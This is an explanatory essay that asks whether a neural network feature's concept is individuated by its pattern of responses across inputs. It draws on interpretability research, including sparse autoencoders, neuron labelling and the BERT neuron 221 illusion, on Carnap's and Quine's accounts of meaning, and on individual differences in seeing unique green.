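# Whether a neural network's concepts are individuated by its response patterns across inputs

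## Units, features and content in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Because engineers choose only how the network learns, nobody knows in advance what the numbers in the middle layers will represent. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to find out. They usually run many inputs through the network, see which ones produce high values in an internal component, and name the component after those inputs. A component whose values are highest for pictures of dog heads is called a "dog head detector", which makes it easy to say that the network has the concept of a dog's head.

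That step leaves open whether the component represents dog heads because of its pattern of responses, or whether the pattern is only evidence and something else determines what the component represents. If the pattern determines what a component represents, any component with the same pattern, in any network, represents the same thing. The answer affects what it takes for two networks to share a concept.

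### From input to activation

A unit, which many papers call a neuron, is a single component that takes a numerical value, its activation, for each input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how each unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, takes a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer and replaces a negative result with zero. Training sets the weights. Suppose a unit has connections from three earlier units, with weights 0.5, −1 and 1. If an image gives those three the activations 2, 0 and 1, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1, and the unit's activation is 2. If another image gives them 0, 2 and 1, the sum is −1, and the activation is 0.

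The first layer takes pixels as input, the next takes the first layer's activations, and so on up to the output. Early layers contain units that respond to edges and curves. Later units combine the outputs of earlier ones to respond to more complicated things. Olah and colleagues traced how the network detects a dog head by combining features such as eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

Language models mostly use a design called the transformer, which works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position it holds a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to the list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step roughly as

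new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the MLP part, itself a small network, transforms the list of numbers at each position separately. So a component of a language model responds to a token together with its surroundings. The word "bank" can produce a different activation in a sentence about loans than in one about rivers.

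In a layer with *d* units, the *d* activations for any input are the coordinates of a point in a *d*-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. A direction in that space gives each unit a fixed weight, and an input's value along the direction is the weighted sum of its activations. With two units and the direction (0.6, 0.8), an input that produces the activations 1 and 2 has the value 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A single unit corresponds to the direction that puts all the weight on that unit. Because a direction has a value for every input, as a unit does, researchers can study it in the same way. A *feature* is a unit or direction that they treat as representing something.

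Researchers turned to directions because single units often respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that such units arise because a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features share units, and they demonstrated this in small artificial networks. The features' directions are then almost at right angles to each other. That large language models also do this is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that units can respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough units to give every feature its own, and other evidence that some representations do not lie along straight directions.

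### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, somebody has to find out which directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes the layer's activations *h* and computes from them a much longer list of numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on, often several times as long as *h*. It then rebuilds *h* as a weighted sum of learned directions φ:

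h ≈ z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + z₃φ₃ + …

Training penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the total size of the *z* values. The second penalty drives most *z* values to zero on any given input, so each point must be reconstructed from a few directions. Each φ is then a candidate feature, and its *z* is the feature's activation.

Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed, often fewer than half of the features reappear, though frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable. The network under study is the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the autoencoder. Enlarging the autoencoder can also split one feature into several, such as a "bank" feature into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Anyone who wants to count a network's concepts by counting these features has to explain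 which run and which autoencoder size give the true count.

A feature that seems to track words beginning with S may stay at zero on the word "short", because the direction of a more specific "short" feature includes part of the first feature's direction. The penalty on activity encourages this, since it is lower for one active feature than for two. Judged by its responses alone, the first feature represents words beginning with S other than "short", but it's hard to believe that this exception comes from the network and not from the autoencoder.

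### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" has a second use, and even the founding papers mix the two. Olah and colleagues place features inside the network when they write that networks "consist of meaningful, understandable features", but they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are in the picture. Elhage and colleagues tend to use the word for what is in the picture. In their ideal classifier, each neuron fires for "a specific visual feature, such as the color red". But as the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out, their paper also counts curve detectors, which are parts of the network, as a feature.

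The philosophical distinction between vehicle and content clears this up, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends it to the field. The *vehicle* is the part of the system that represents something, such as a unit or a direction. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, such as an object, a property or a category. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content. "Feature", as defined above, refers to the vehicle. A concept, as the word is used here, is a feature together with its content. Barez and colleagues instead define a concept as a reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow that it may have no natural human description. The definition used here should allow for this too, because a feature can have a content for which nobody has a word.

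In philosophy, the *extension* of a concept is everything it applies to. The extension of the concept of a dog is all dogs, including those never photographed. It can differ from the set of inputs that activate a dog feature, since the feature can miss a dog or respond to something else. Philosophers also use the term *individuate*. To individuate concepts is to settle when two of them count as the same. Two copies of *Emma*, for example, are two books but one novel, so the right count depends on whether one is individuating books or novels.

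Individuating a concept is different from detecting it. The inputs that activate a feature might be an excellent guide to its content without being what gives it that content, just as fingerprints can reliably identify a man without making him who he is. Williams and colleagues treat the question of what gives a feature its content separately, as one for a theory of content, meaning an account of how particular contents get assigned to particular vehicles. Some of the theories philosophers have proposed start from the information that a vehicle carries about the world. Others start from a structural match between the system's internal activity and the domain it represents, much as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Neither kind of theory follows from the fact that researchers label features by their responses.

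### How researchers label a feature

Most labelling starts from responses. The simplest way is to collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and see what they share. Olah and colleagues did this for the curve detectors of InceptionV1 with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The top images reliably showed curves in the expected orientation. They also looked at images that activated the units less strongly, which showed less perfect curves or curves slightly off the angle, and they tested the units on artificial curves. These extra checks are needed because a unit's top images can look uniform even when it responds more weakly to something quite different.

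*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reviews methods that automatically label units with concepts. One of them, CLIP-Dissect, takes the images that activate a unit most and uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, to pick the best match from a list of 20,000 common English words.

An older method, Network Dissection, uses images in which people have outlined every object and part. A unit in this kind of network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations. The method keeps the places where the map exceeds a threshold and compares them with the outlined regions for a concept such as *head*. The score is the area of overlap divided by the area that either covers, with both areas summed over all the images. If the active regions cover 100 pixels in total, the outlined heads cover 80 and the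 overlap is 60, the score is 60 / 120 = 0.5. If the score passes a set level, the method labels the unit with that concept.

The weakness is that the label has to come from a prepared list. Lee and colleagues describe a later variant that permits logical combinations, such as "water or river, but not blue", and finds labels that fit better. The units may really represent these odd combinations, but it is equally possible that the labels fit better only because a richer vocabulary can always match a set of responses more closely. The overlap score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

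An autoencoder may extract millions of features from a language model, so researchers now use another language model to label them. Barez and colleagues describe the usual procedure in their 2026 survey. A model such as GPT-4 reads a sample of texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes a description, such as "This feature activates on Python code related to file I/O operations" (code that reads and writes files). A second model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and descriptions that score low go back for another attempt.

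This is a better test than looking at examples, because the description has to work on text that wasn't used to produce it. But even a description with a perfect score, which would predict every activation of the feature, would not show what the network does with those activations. To learn that, researchers have to suppress or boost the feature and watch the output, and Lee and colleagues class such experiments separately. For Barez and colleagues, a structure in activation space is by definition a feature for a concept only if it both predicts the concept and has a causal bearing on it.

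### Functionalism

The idea that a state gets its identity from what it does is much older than interpretability. Philosophers of mind call it functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists hold that what makes something a pain, a thought or a desire is its role in the system, whatever the system is made of. That role consists of the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. In the standard toy example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause. It tends to make one believe that the body is damaged and want the state to end, and it makes one wince or moan unless some stronger desire interferes. On this view, a silicon Martian with a state in that role would be in pain.

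Functionalists define a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states, whereas the behaviourists before them tried to define mental states by dispositions to behave. Someone who believes that it will rain may take an umbrella, but not if he enjoys singing in the rain. The belief produces particular behaviour only in combination with other states, so its definition has to mention them. Early functionalists modelled this on a computer's table of instructions. Each line of the table specifies the next state and the output for a given internal state and input, so what a state is depends on its place in the whole table.

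One can apply this scheme to a feature without deciding whether neural networks have minds. The inputs that activate the feature correspond to the first part of the role, its connections with other features to the second, and its effect on the output to the third. A *response profile* gives the feature's activation for each input in a stated set, so it covers only the first part. Someone who holds that a concept is just its response profile agrees with the functionalist that the material doesn't matter, but leaves out the other two parts of the role, including everything that happens after the feature becomes active.

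## The claim that a concept is its pattern of responses

Since researchers label features by their responses, it is tempting to conclude that the responses settle the content completely. That conclusion is the response-pattern thesis. For two features *f* and *g* and a stated set of inputs *S*:

*f* and *g* have the same content if and only if *f*(x) = *g*(x) for every input x in *S*

The formula combines the claim that matching profiles imply matching contents with its converse, that matching contents imply matching profiles. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. The formula also requires activations to agree exactly, and it does not specify which inputs belong in *S*. Much of the thesis's plausibility depends on how strict the match must be and which inputs are included.

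### Features and labels as functions

The notation comes from work on labelling. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats a feature as a function *f* from inputs to activations, and a concept label as a function *c* from inputs to the probability that the concept is present. The label "cat" becomes a function that is close to 1 on pictures with cats and close to 0 on the rest. Human annotators or a model such as CLIP can supply the values.

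To label a feature, one needs a list *C* of candidate labels, a probe set of inputs and a measure of similarity, sim(*f*, *c*). The method then picks

ĉ = the label *c* in *C* with the highest sim(*f*, *c*) on the probe set

If sim measures accuracy, it is the share of inputs on which *f*, converted to 0 or 1, equals *c*. Sim can also be Network Dissection's overlap score. Yan and colleagues describe the procedure as roughly machine learning in reverse, since it searches for a human label that fits part of a network instead of training a network to fit a label.

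Similarity comes in degrees, whereas the thesis concerns sameness, so a label can fit a feature well without being its content. The definition of *c* also contains an unstated philosophical assumption. If a concept is a function on inputs, then two descriptions that hold of exactly the same inputs are one concept by definition, without any evidence from inside a network. *Neural Networks and Denotation* (Allen, 2021) makes the same assumption explicit by identifying a property with a subset of all the inputs that a model can take. This is convenient for the mathematics, but it means that nobody can cite the mathematics as support for the thesis.

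### How closely the activations have to agree

Exact agreement is too strict for most purposes. If someone doubles all the weights coming into one of InceptionV1's units and halves all the weights going out, the unit's activation doubles but the network's output stays the same on every input. The exact version of the thesis implies that the unit now has a different content, which seems wrong.

In a looser version, *f* and *g* count as the same if one is a positive multiple of the other. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, ignore scale because a 1 from a unit that ranges from 0 to 1 may matter as much to later layers as a 10 from a unit that ranges from 0 to 10. They divide each unit's activations by its largest absolute activation in the data before comparing them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) uses Pearson correlation, which ignores both scale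 and a constant shift, to check whether autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet duplicate the model's neurons. When the researchers inspected features by hand alongside their most correlated neurons, the two usually had almost nothing in common.

One can also record only whether the activation passes a threshold. Allen calls it "simple denotation" when a neuron, or every neuron in a group, is active above a fixed level. In their simulations, Yan and colleagues count the top 5% of activations as 1 and the rest as 0.

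The relational version compares the distances between a layer's responses to different inputs, rather than the responses of individual units. This is useful for comparing whole networks but gives odd results for a single feature. Suppose a feature *f* ranges from 0 to 4 and is high for dogs, and a second feature has the activation 4 − *f*, so it is high for everything except dogs. Any two inputs are as far apart on one feature as on the other, so a distance-based comparison of these two features alone would give "dog" and "not a dog" the same content.

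### A worked example

Take two features and six pictures, and pretend that no other inputs are possible.

| Input | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 4 | 8 |
| Poodle | 2 | 4 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf | 3 | 4 |
| Toy dog | 0 | 6 |

The training data contain the beagle, poodle, cat and truck. The researchers' probe set happens to contain only the cat and the truck. In deployment, at a wildlife park, the network receives the four training pictures and the wolf. Nobody ever shows it the toy dog. For the threshold version, a feature counts as active above 1, and for the relational version distances may differ by a common factor. Whether *f* and *g* have the same content then depends on the row and the column:

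| Version | Probe set | Training data | Deployment | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact activations | same | different | different | different |
| Up to rescaling | same | same | different | different |
| Relational profile | same | same | different | different |
| Above a threshold | same | same | same | different |

On the training data, *g* is always twice *f*, so the two features match up to rescaling. They no longer match once the wolf is included, because *g* would have to be 6 and is 4. The relational match fails too, since *g* gives the wolf and the poodle the same value, while *f* gives them values 1 apart. The features still match under the threshold version until the toy dog is included, because it activates only *g*.

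The result also depends on the threshold. If it were 3, the poodle would activate *g* but not *f*, and the features would already differ on the training data. If the threshold instead depends on rank, so that the two inputs with the highest activations count as active, the poodle activates *f* in the training data but not in deployment, where the wolf takes its place, even though the poodle's activation is 2 in both.

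### Which inputs belong in the set

Bäuerle and colleagues treat the choice of inputs as a practical matter and allow training data, test data or something else. But if the response profile is supposed to determine a concept's content, the choice of inputs needs a justification.

Training data have the advantage of having shaped the feature, but comparing responses on them cannot distinguish properties that always occur together in training. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly represents cloudiness in the lung but really responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. If the markings and the cloudiness always coincide in the training set, responses on that set cannot show which one the neuron represents. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, make the same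 point with apples. If an experimenter uses a variety in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones are not, a brain response to colour can be mistaken for a response to ripeness. Testing a variety that is sometimes ripe while still green would separate the two.

A probe set can include such cases if a researcher thinks of them, but then a feature's content depends on which pictures the researcher happened to collect. It would be very odd for a fact about the network to depend on that choice, even if it is tolerable for a test to do so. Deployment inputs are less arbitrary, but they change whenever people use the network for a new task, and a feature's content would have to change with them even if the network's weights stayed the same.

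The remaining option is to include all possible inputs, as Allen does when defining properties. This removes the arbitrariness but includes too many inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and nearly every combination of them looks like static. Two features could agree on every photograph ever taken and still have different contents because they disagree on static. A defender of the thesis probably wants something in between, such as all possible natural images, but would then have to say what makes an image natural without appealing to the concepts the thesis is meant to explain.

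When the inputs are single tokens, the full set is the model's vocabulary, which is small enough to check. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) does this for features that seem to track a word's first letter. Across 36 autoencoders and 26 letters, the autoencoder's nearest counterpart to the letter came close to matching it in only 5% of the 936 cases, and no single unit matched a letter exactly. The autoencoders had learned something more like "the letter is near the start". This difference was not visible in scores on held-out tokens, which is a good reason to distrust such scores as a test of whether two concepts are the same.

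### From a sample to the whole profile

Checking the full set is rarely possible, so researchers have to generalise from a sample. Yan and colleagues prove how far they can go. They assume that the list *C* is finite and that the probe inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every label's score on the probe set lies within a margin *r* of its true score on the distribution. For accuracy on *n* probe inputs and |*C*| labels, the margin is

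r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, *r* is about 0.023. The label that scores highest on the probe set is then at most 2*r*, or 4.6 percentage points, less accurate than the best label on the list. The margin grows with the number of labels because a bad label is more likely to fit the sample by chance when there are more of them.

Accuracy converged fastest of the five measures in Yan and colleagues' simulations, but it can be a poor guide to a feature's content. One simulated concept occurs in 1 input in 1,000, and the feature is active on 5% of inputs. The probabilities they chose imply that feature and label agree on 95% of inputs, mostly because the feature is inactive and the concept absent. Yet the concept is present in only 1.8% of the inputs that activate the feature. Their more ordinary concept is present in 60% of the activating inputs, but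 accuracy is only slightly higher, at 96%. Recall, the share of the concept's instances that activate the feature, isn't inflated by agreement on absences. But 10,000 images would contain only about ten instances of the rare concept, so the estimate would be very noisy.

Allen's own experiment has a similar weakness. He trained a network to choose which chess piece to move, then trained a linear classifier to predict from the network's activations whether White was ahead in material. The classifier was right 77% of the time, which he counts as high accuracy. White was ahead in 76% of the positions, so a classifier that always answered yes would have done about as well.

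Yan and colleagues' bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the probe inputs. They offer a separate test of stability, which resamples the original probe set 100 times with replacement, labels the feature on each new set, and keeps the most frequent labels until they cover at least 95 of the runs. On an image classifier, Network Dissection gave steadier and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose labels included "fostering" and "bibliographic". The test is useful for measuring how much a label depends on which inputs happened to be drawn. But every new set contains only inputs from the original, so a label that fits only one kind of text could pass perfectly if the original contained only that kind.

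### Neuron 221 in BERT

The best-known case of labels that hold for only one kind of text involves BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through the model. The sentences came from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 final-layer activations at a marker token that stands for the sentence as a whole. They then read the ten sentences from each source that most activated a given neuron.

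On Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Many other neurons also showed different patterns in different sources, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

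Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-activating set or a random one. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) and 27 of 33 randomly chosen directions in activation space (82%), but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%). The samples are too small to rule out a modest difference between neurons and random directions, but neurons showed no sign of being easier to interpret.

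Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to three causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, so a direction reaches its highest values among different sentences in each. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the top ten for any direction are likely to have something in common. And some annotators saw patterns more readily than others. However, a few directions do seem to track something general. Within a single dataset, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs. For 1.9% of pairs, this held in all four datasets, far more than expected by chance.

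On the response-pattern thesis, neuron 221's content has to do with songs if *S* contains only Quora questions, and with pockets if *S* contains only novels. Anyone who wants the neuron to have a single content has to put all the sources in *S*. The content is then whatever condition fits the whole profile, and quite possibly there is no word for it. So the study shows that it is a mistake to read a feature's content off its top activations in one corpus, but it doesn't refute the thesis if *S* is wide enough.

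Random directions are a harder problem for the thesis, because each has a response profile as definite as any neuron's and so seems to have a content too. A defender can reply that the thesis is only about when two features share a content, not which directions are features. I think that reply works, but the defender must then accept that something other than responses determines which directions represent anything.

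Most of this research no longer studies single neurons in BERT, but both problems have recurred. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4's descriptions correlated at 0.8 or better with the activations of more than 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 but failed for the vast majority. Newer methods allow for neurons with several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) pools top examples from chat logs and web pages and counts the distinct concepts for each neuron. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, descriptions of autoencoder features predicted held-out activations more accurately on average than descriptions of neurons did, and the features were more specific.

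A stronger version of the random control has since appeared, however. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that the usual scores for automatic descriptions fail to separate a trained language model from one with randomised weights. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checks whether adding wrong labels to a concept lowers the score, as it should, and finds that the correlation over top-activating and random inputs fails this check. The paper also recommends confirming a description on several datasets, which can expose a label that holds for only one corpus. But whether the model uses the direction is a separate, causal question, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

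### Carnap's robot and Quine's stimulus meaning

In the 1950s, philosophers of language applied a similar idea to speakers and words. The logician Rudolf Carnap wrote *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955) in answer to W. V. Quine, who doubted that the notion of meaning was scientifically respectable and wanted behavioural criteria for it. Carnap supplied them because this seemed a simpler way to meet the objection than waiting for the concept to prove useful in logic. He didn't believe that a concept in logic needs such criteria to be useful.

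Carnap calls the relevant part of meaning *intension*. The intension of a predicate for a speaker is roughly the general condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the predicate to it. Suppose one linguist translates a German speaker's "Pferd" as "horse" and another as "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, the speaker's verdicts on actual things can't decide between the two translations. Carnap's solution is to ask about possible things as well. The linguist describes a horse with one horn, or shows a picture of one, and asks whether it would be a *Pferd*. Carnap allows even cases that the laws of nature exclude. In the terms used here, *S* has to include merely possible inputs.

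Carnap then replaces the speaker with a robot. It has one input organ for seeing objects, another for reading descriptions and a third for receiving a predicate, and it answers yes, answers no or gives no answer. An investigator could test the robot by presenting things to it. With a detailed enough blueprint, he could also calculate its answers, even for things that don't exist, such as unicorns. Carnap considers calculation the more powerful method because it can give a general answer rather than only instances.

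He noticed that an investigator can't always work out how the robot would respond to something that breaks a law of nature. To predict the robot's behaviour, the investigator may need the law that iron is solid at 60 °F, at least to rule out the cogwheels melting. If he then supposes that the robot is looking at liquid iron at 60 °F, his premises contradict each other and any prediction follows from them. He can still work out what the robot would do with a card that describes such iron, because the card breaks no law.

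Interpretability researchers are in the position of Carnap's investigator. They have the weights, so they can compute *f*(x) for any input they can construct, whether or not anything like it exists. Bradley Allen's *Carnap's Robot Redux* carries out a version of the thought experiment with a language model, which receives a definition and a description of an individual and outputs whether the individual falls under the concept. This method relies on the model's answers, whereas the response-pattern thesis applies the idea to an internal component, which receives no question and does not output whether a word applies.

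Quine (1960) sets out a stricter criterion in *Word and Object*. He defines the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a speaker at a time, as the class of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. The negative stimulus meaning is the class that would prompt dissent, and the stimulus meaning is the pair of the two. A stimulation prompts assent only if there is some earlier stimulation after which the speaker would dissent, and the new one would change that answer to assent. Some stimulations, such as a glimpse too poor to support a verdict, belong to neither class. A threshold version of the response-pattern thesis could allow for such cases by using two thresholds with a gap between them.

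For Quine, a stimulation is a pattern of light on the eye over a short period, or its counterpart in another sense. He chose stimulations over objects because a good enough fake rabbit produces the same stimulation as a real one. Similarly, a classifier receives pixels, so a dog and a replica of a dog that produce the same pixels are the same input, and no response profile can distinguish them.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains, Quine wanted evidence for meaning to be public, drawn from external objects that several observers can examine together, and he thought the unexplained idea of meaning didn't merit a place in serious science. He also said that looking deep into the speaker's head would be inappropriate even if it were feasible, because he was after socially taught usage and wanted to avoid "idiosyncratic neural routings". This makes him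 a slightly awkward ancestor for a thesis about single neurons, which borrows the form of his criterion but applies it to the neural details he wanted to leave out.

Quine did not think that a sentence's stimulus meaning, the pattern of stimuli that prompt a speaker to assent to it or dissent from it, always amounts to its meaning. It comes close for "Red" but falls far short for "Bachelor", because which faces prompt assent depends on whom the speaker knows. Two speakers who understand "Bachelor" equally well can therefore have very different stimulus meanings for it. Yet for any one speaker, "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man" have the same stimulus meaning. Matching responses are thus a better guide to synonymy within one speaker than between two, and the same may be true of networks.

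### Evidence and constitution

Two inferences are easy to confuse. The first is a statistical inference from activations on a probe set to the whole response profile. The second is an inference from the response profile to the concept's content. A larger sample makes the first more reliable but doesn't help with the second.

The response-pattern thesis would justify the second inference because it is *constitutive*, meaning that having the same content consists in having the same profile. On the weaker and much more common *evidential* view, the profile is evidence of the content, but something else determines it, such as the feature's history in training or its downstream use. The two views can lead to different conclusions when profiles differ slightly. Someone who holds the constitutive thesis for all six inputs in the example has to conclude from the toy dog alone that *f* and *g* have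 different contents, while someone who holds the evidential view can say that both features represent dogs and that *g*'s response to the toy is an error.

Pohl and colleagues treat responses as evidence. They list four kinds of finding that neuroscientists use to support the claim that a neural response represents some property: sensitivity (the response carries information about the property), specificity (it varies with little else), invariance (it stays the same when other properties change) and functionality (the brain uses it downstream). A response profile bears on the first three but can't establish functionality.

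Yan and colleagues are harder to classify. They ask whether a label captures "the neuron's underlying function", and then reduce this to whether sim(*f*, *c*) is actually high. This reduction is reasonable if the goal is labels that predict activations, but it answers the question about content only if the constitutive thesis is true, and they don't argue for that thesis.

Quine's linguist doesn't require an exact match in stimulus meaning to translate a word. A speaker who has just seen rabbits nearby will assent to the local word for "rabbit" when he sees only a movement in the grass. The linguist, who hasn't seen the rabbits, won't assent to "rabbit". The two words therefore differ in stimulus meaning, but the linguist still translates one as the other because the match is close, and he attributes the remaining differences to interference.

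## The argument from differences in colour perception

The response-pattern thesis is most appealing in the case of colour. People with normal eyesight disagree about which light is pure green, and nobody knows how to show that one is right and another wrong. It is natural to conclude that each person has a slightly different concept of green because their responses differ. If that is true of people, it might also be true of a network's features.

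### Disagreement about pure green

Most greens look slightly bluish or slightly yellowish. A green that looks like neither is *unique green*, and psychologists define unique red, yellow and blue in the same way. To find where someone sees unique green, they show the person lights that each contain a narrow band of wavelengths, measured in nanometres (nm). Hansen (2016), in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, gives the results of an earlier experiment with 50 people who had normal colour vision:

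| Wavelength of unique green | People |
|---|---|
| 490 nm | 5 |
| 500 nm | 11 |
| 503 nm | 15 |
| 507 nm | 12 |
| 513 nm | 5 |
| 517 nm | 2 |

For each of these wavelengths, at least 35 of the 50 people placed unique green somewhere else. Hansen also cites a much wider range for unique green, from 490 to 555 nm, which overlaps with the ranges for unique blue (458 to 495 nm) and unique yellow (544 to 594 nm). A light of 492 nm could therefore be pure green to one person and pure blue to another.

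Abramov, Gordon and colleagues (2012), in *Sex and vision II*, measured colour appearance in 105 people, after excluding anyone with a colour deficiency. Participants saw half-second flashes and reported what percentage of the colour was red, yellow, green or blue. The researchers calculated each person's unique hues from these answers. They used two optical systems, one with the natural pupil and one that focused the light through its central 2 mm. The averages, in nanometres, were:

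| Group | Unique yellow | Unique green | Unique blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, natural pupil | 579.9 | 513.5 | 466.5 |
| Women, natural pupil | 578.4 | 512.8 | 462.3 |
| Men, centre of pupil | 577.1 | 507.4 | 463.2 |
| Women, centre of pupil | 574.2 | 503.3 | 461.7 |

On average, men needed a wavelength 2.2 nm longer than women did to see the same hue. The optics made a bigger difference to the wavelength of unique green, which was 6.1 nm shorter for men and 9.5 nm shorter for women when the light came through the centre of the pupil. Different participants used each optical system, but the same laboratory had already found that the optics shift the hues people see.

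Colour blindness involves larger differences. Normal colour vision depends on three types of cone, the receptor cells in the eye that respond mainly to long, middle or short wavelengths. A *dichromat* has only two working types. Red-green colour blindness, which also includes milder conditions, affects about 8% of men and 0.6% of women of European descent, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*. People with it confuse red with brown, green with brown, and pink with grey. It is hard to establish what they see instead. *Orthogonal Relations and Color Constancy in Dichromatic Colorblindness* describes estimates from rare people with one normal and one dichromatic eye. These estimates suggest that dichromats see blue at about 470 nm and yellow at about 575 nm, though other researchers dispute this.

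### From different responses to different concepts

An example by the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Red and the Real* discusses in a review of his book, has two people look at the same colour chip. To John it looks pure green, and to Jane it looks green-blue, because their visual systems differ from birth. The argument for the response-pattern thesis would then go as follows:

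1. John and Jane respond differently to the same chip.
2. There is no principled ground for calling either of them mistaken.
3. So each is right by the standard of their own concept of unique green.
4. Nothing relevant differs between them except their responses.
5. So responses individuate the concept.

In a version of this argument for networks, two image classifiers take the place of John and Jane, and an image that activates one classifier's "green" feature but not the other's takes the place of the chip. No published work seems to make this argument, so this version is a reconstruction. The forum post *Is “red” for GPT-4 the same as “red” for you?* covers a similar subject, but it starts from a method for aligning similarity judgements rather than from perceptual variation.

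### Colours and colour concepts

The opening steps resemble an argument that Cohen (2006), in *Color and Perceptual Variation Revisited*, directs against colour physicalism. Physicalists identify colours with physical properties of objects, such as the proportion of light a surface reflects at each wavelength. Cohen argues that there is no good reason to count John right and Jane wrong, or the reverse. It is also implausible that both are wrong, so both must be right. But the chip can't be both pure green and bluish in the same sense, so Cohen concludes that it is pure green for John in his circumstances and bluish for Jane in hers.

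Cohen's *Color Relationalism* defines colour relationalism as the view that colours are constituted in terms of relations to perceiving subjects and perceptual circumstances. Cohen compares being coloured to being a teacher, since a person is a teacher only in relation to students.

Step 3 doesn't follow from Cohen's conclusion about colours, because it needs John and Jane to have different concepts, and relationalism explains how both their judgements can be true without supposing that they do. Suppose a woman teaches Anna but not Ben. Anna can truly say "She's my teacher" and Ben can truly say "She isn't mine", yet they have the same concept of a teacher. In the same way, John and Jane could share one concept of unique green, that of a green with no blue or yellow in it, and both be right because the chip stands in different relations to them. Someone could also think that colours are physical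 properties and still hold that responses individuate people's concepts of them.

Pluralists such as Mark Kalderon accept that John and Jane are both right but reject relationalism. They say that the chip has several colours at once, none of which depends on a perceiver, and that different visual systems detect different ones. This view suits step 3 better, since John's and Jane's concepts would then apply to different properties. But a pluralist can say that the concepts differ because they apply to different properties, and that the responses matter only because they help determine which properties those are.

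Mario Gómez-Torrente, whose view Hansen discusses, compares "green" to "hot". If one person counts water as hot from 35 °C and another from 40 °C, they can disagree about water at 35 °C and both speak truly. They order temperatures the same way and differ only in where they draw the line. Few people would say they have different concepts of heat. If John and Jane differ in the same way, step 3 gives too much weight to where each draws the line.

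Hansen shows that the comparison with heat fails for "greener than". Someone who sees unique green at 500 nm will find a 500 nm light greener than a 510 nm light, and someone who sees it at 510 nm will find the opposite. If two people disagreed like this about which of two baths was hotter, they couldn't both be right unless one of them was using the word oddly. Even people who agree that unique green is at 500 nm may disagree about whether 490 or 510 nm is closer to it, so people differ in more than where they place a threshold. Similarly, if one feature responds more strongly to 500 nm than to 510 nm and another does the reverse, no positive rescaling will make their response profiles match. This supports step 1, but it doesn't show that a difference in ranking is a difference in concept.

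### Whether one of them is mistaken

Alex Byrne and David Hilbert, and separately Michael Tye, reply that one perceiver may be misperceiving the chip. As Hansen explains their position, one judgement about unique green may be correct even if we have no independent reason to favour any of them and don't know which it is. If several thermometers in a room gave readings a degree apart and nobody had a better instrument to check them with, no one would conclude that the room had several temperatures, or that each thermometer measured a different quantity.

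In *Comments*, a reply to Cohen, Byrne (2006) points out that Cohen's argument applies beyond physicalism to any view on which people often misperceive colours slightly. One such view is that colours are simple properties which physics doesn't describe.

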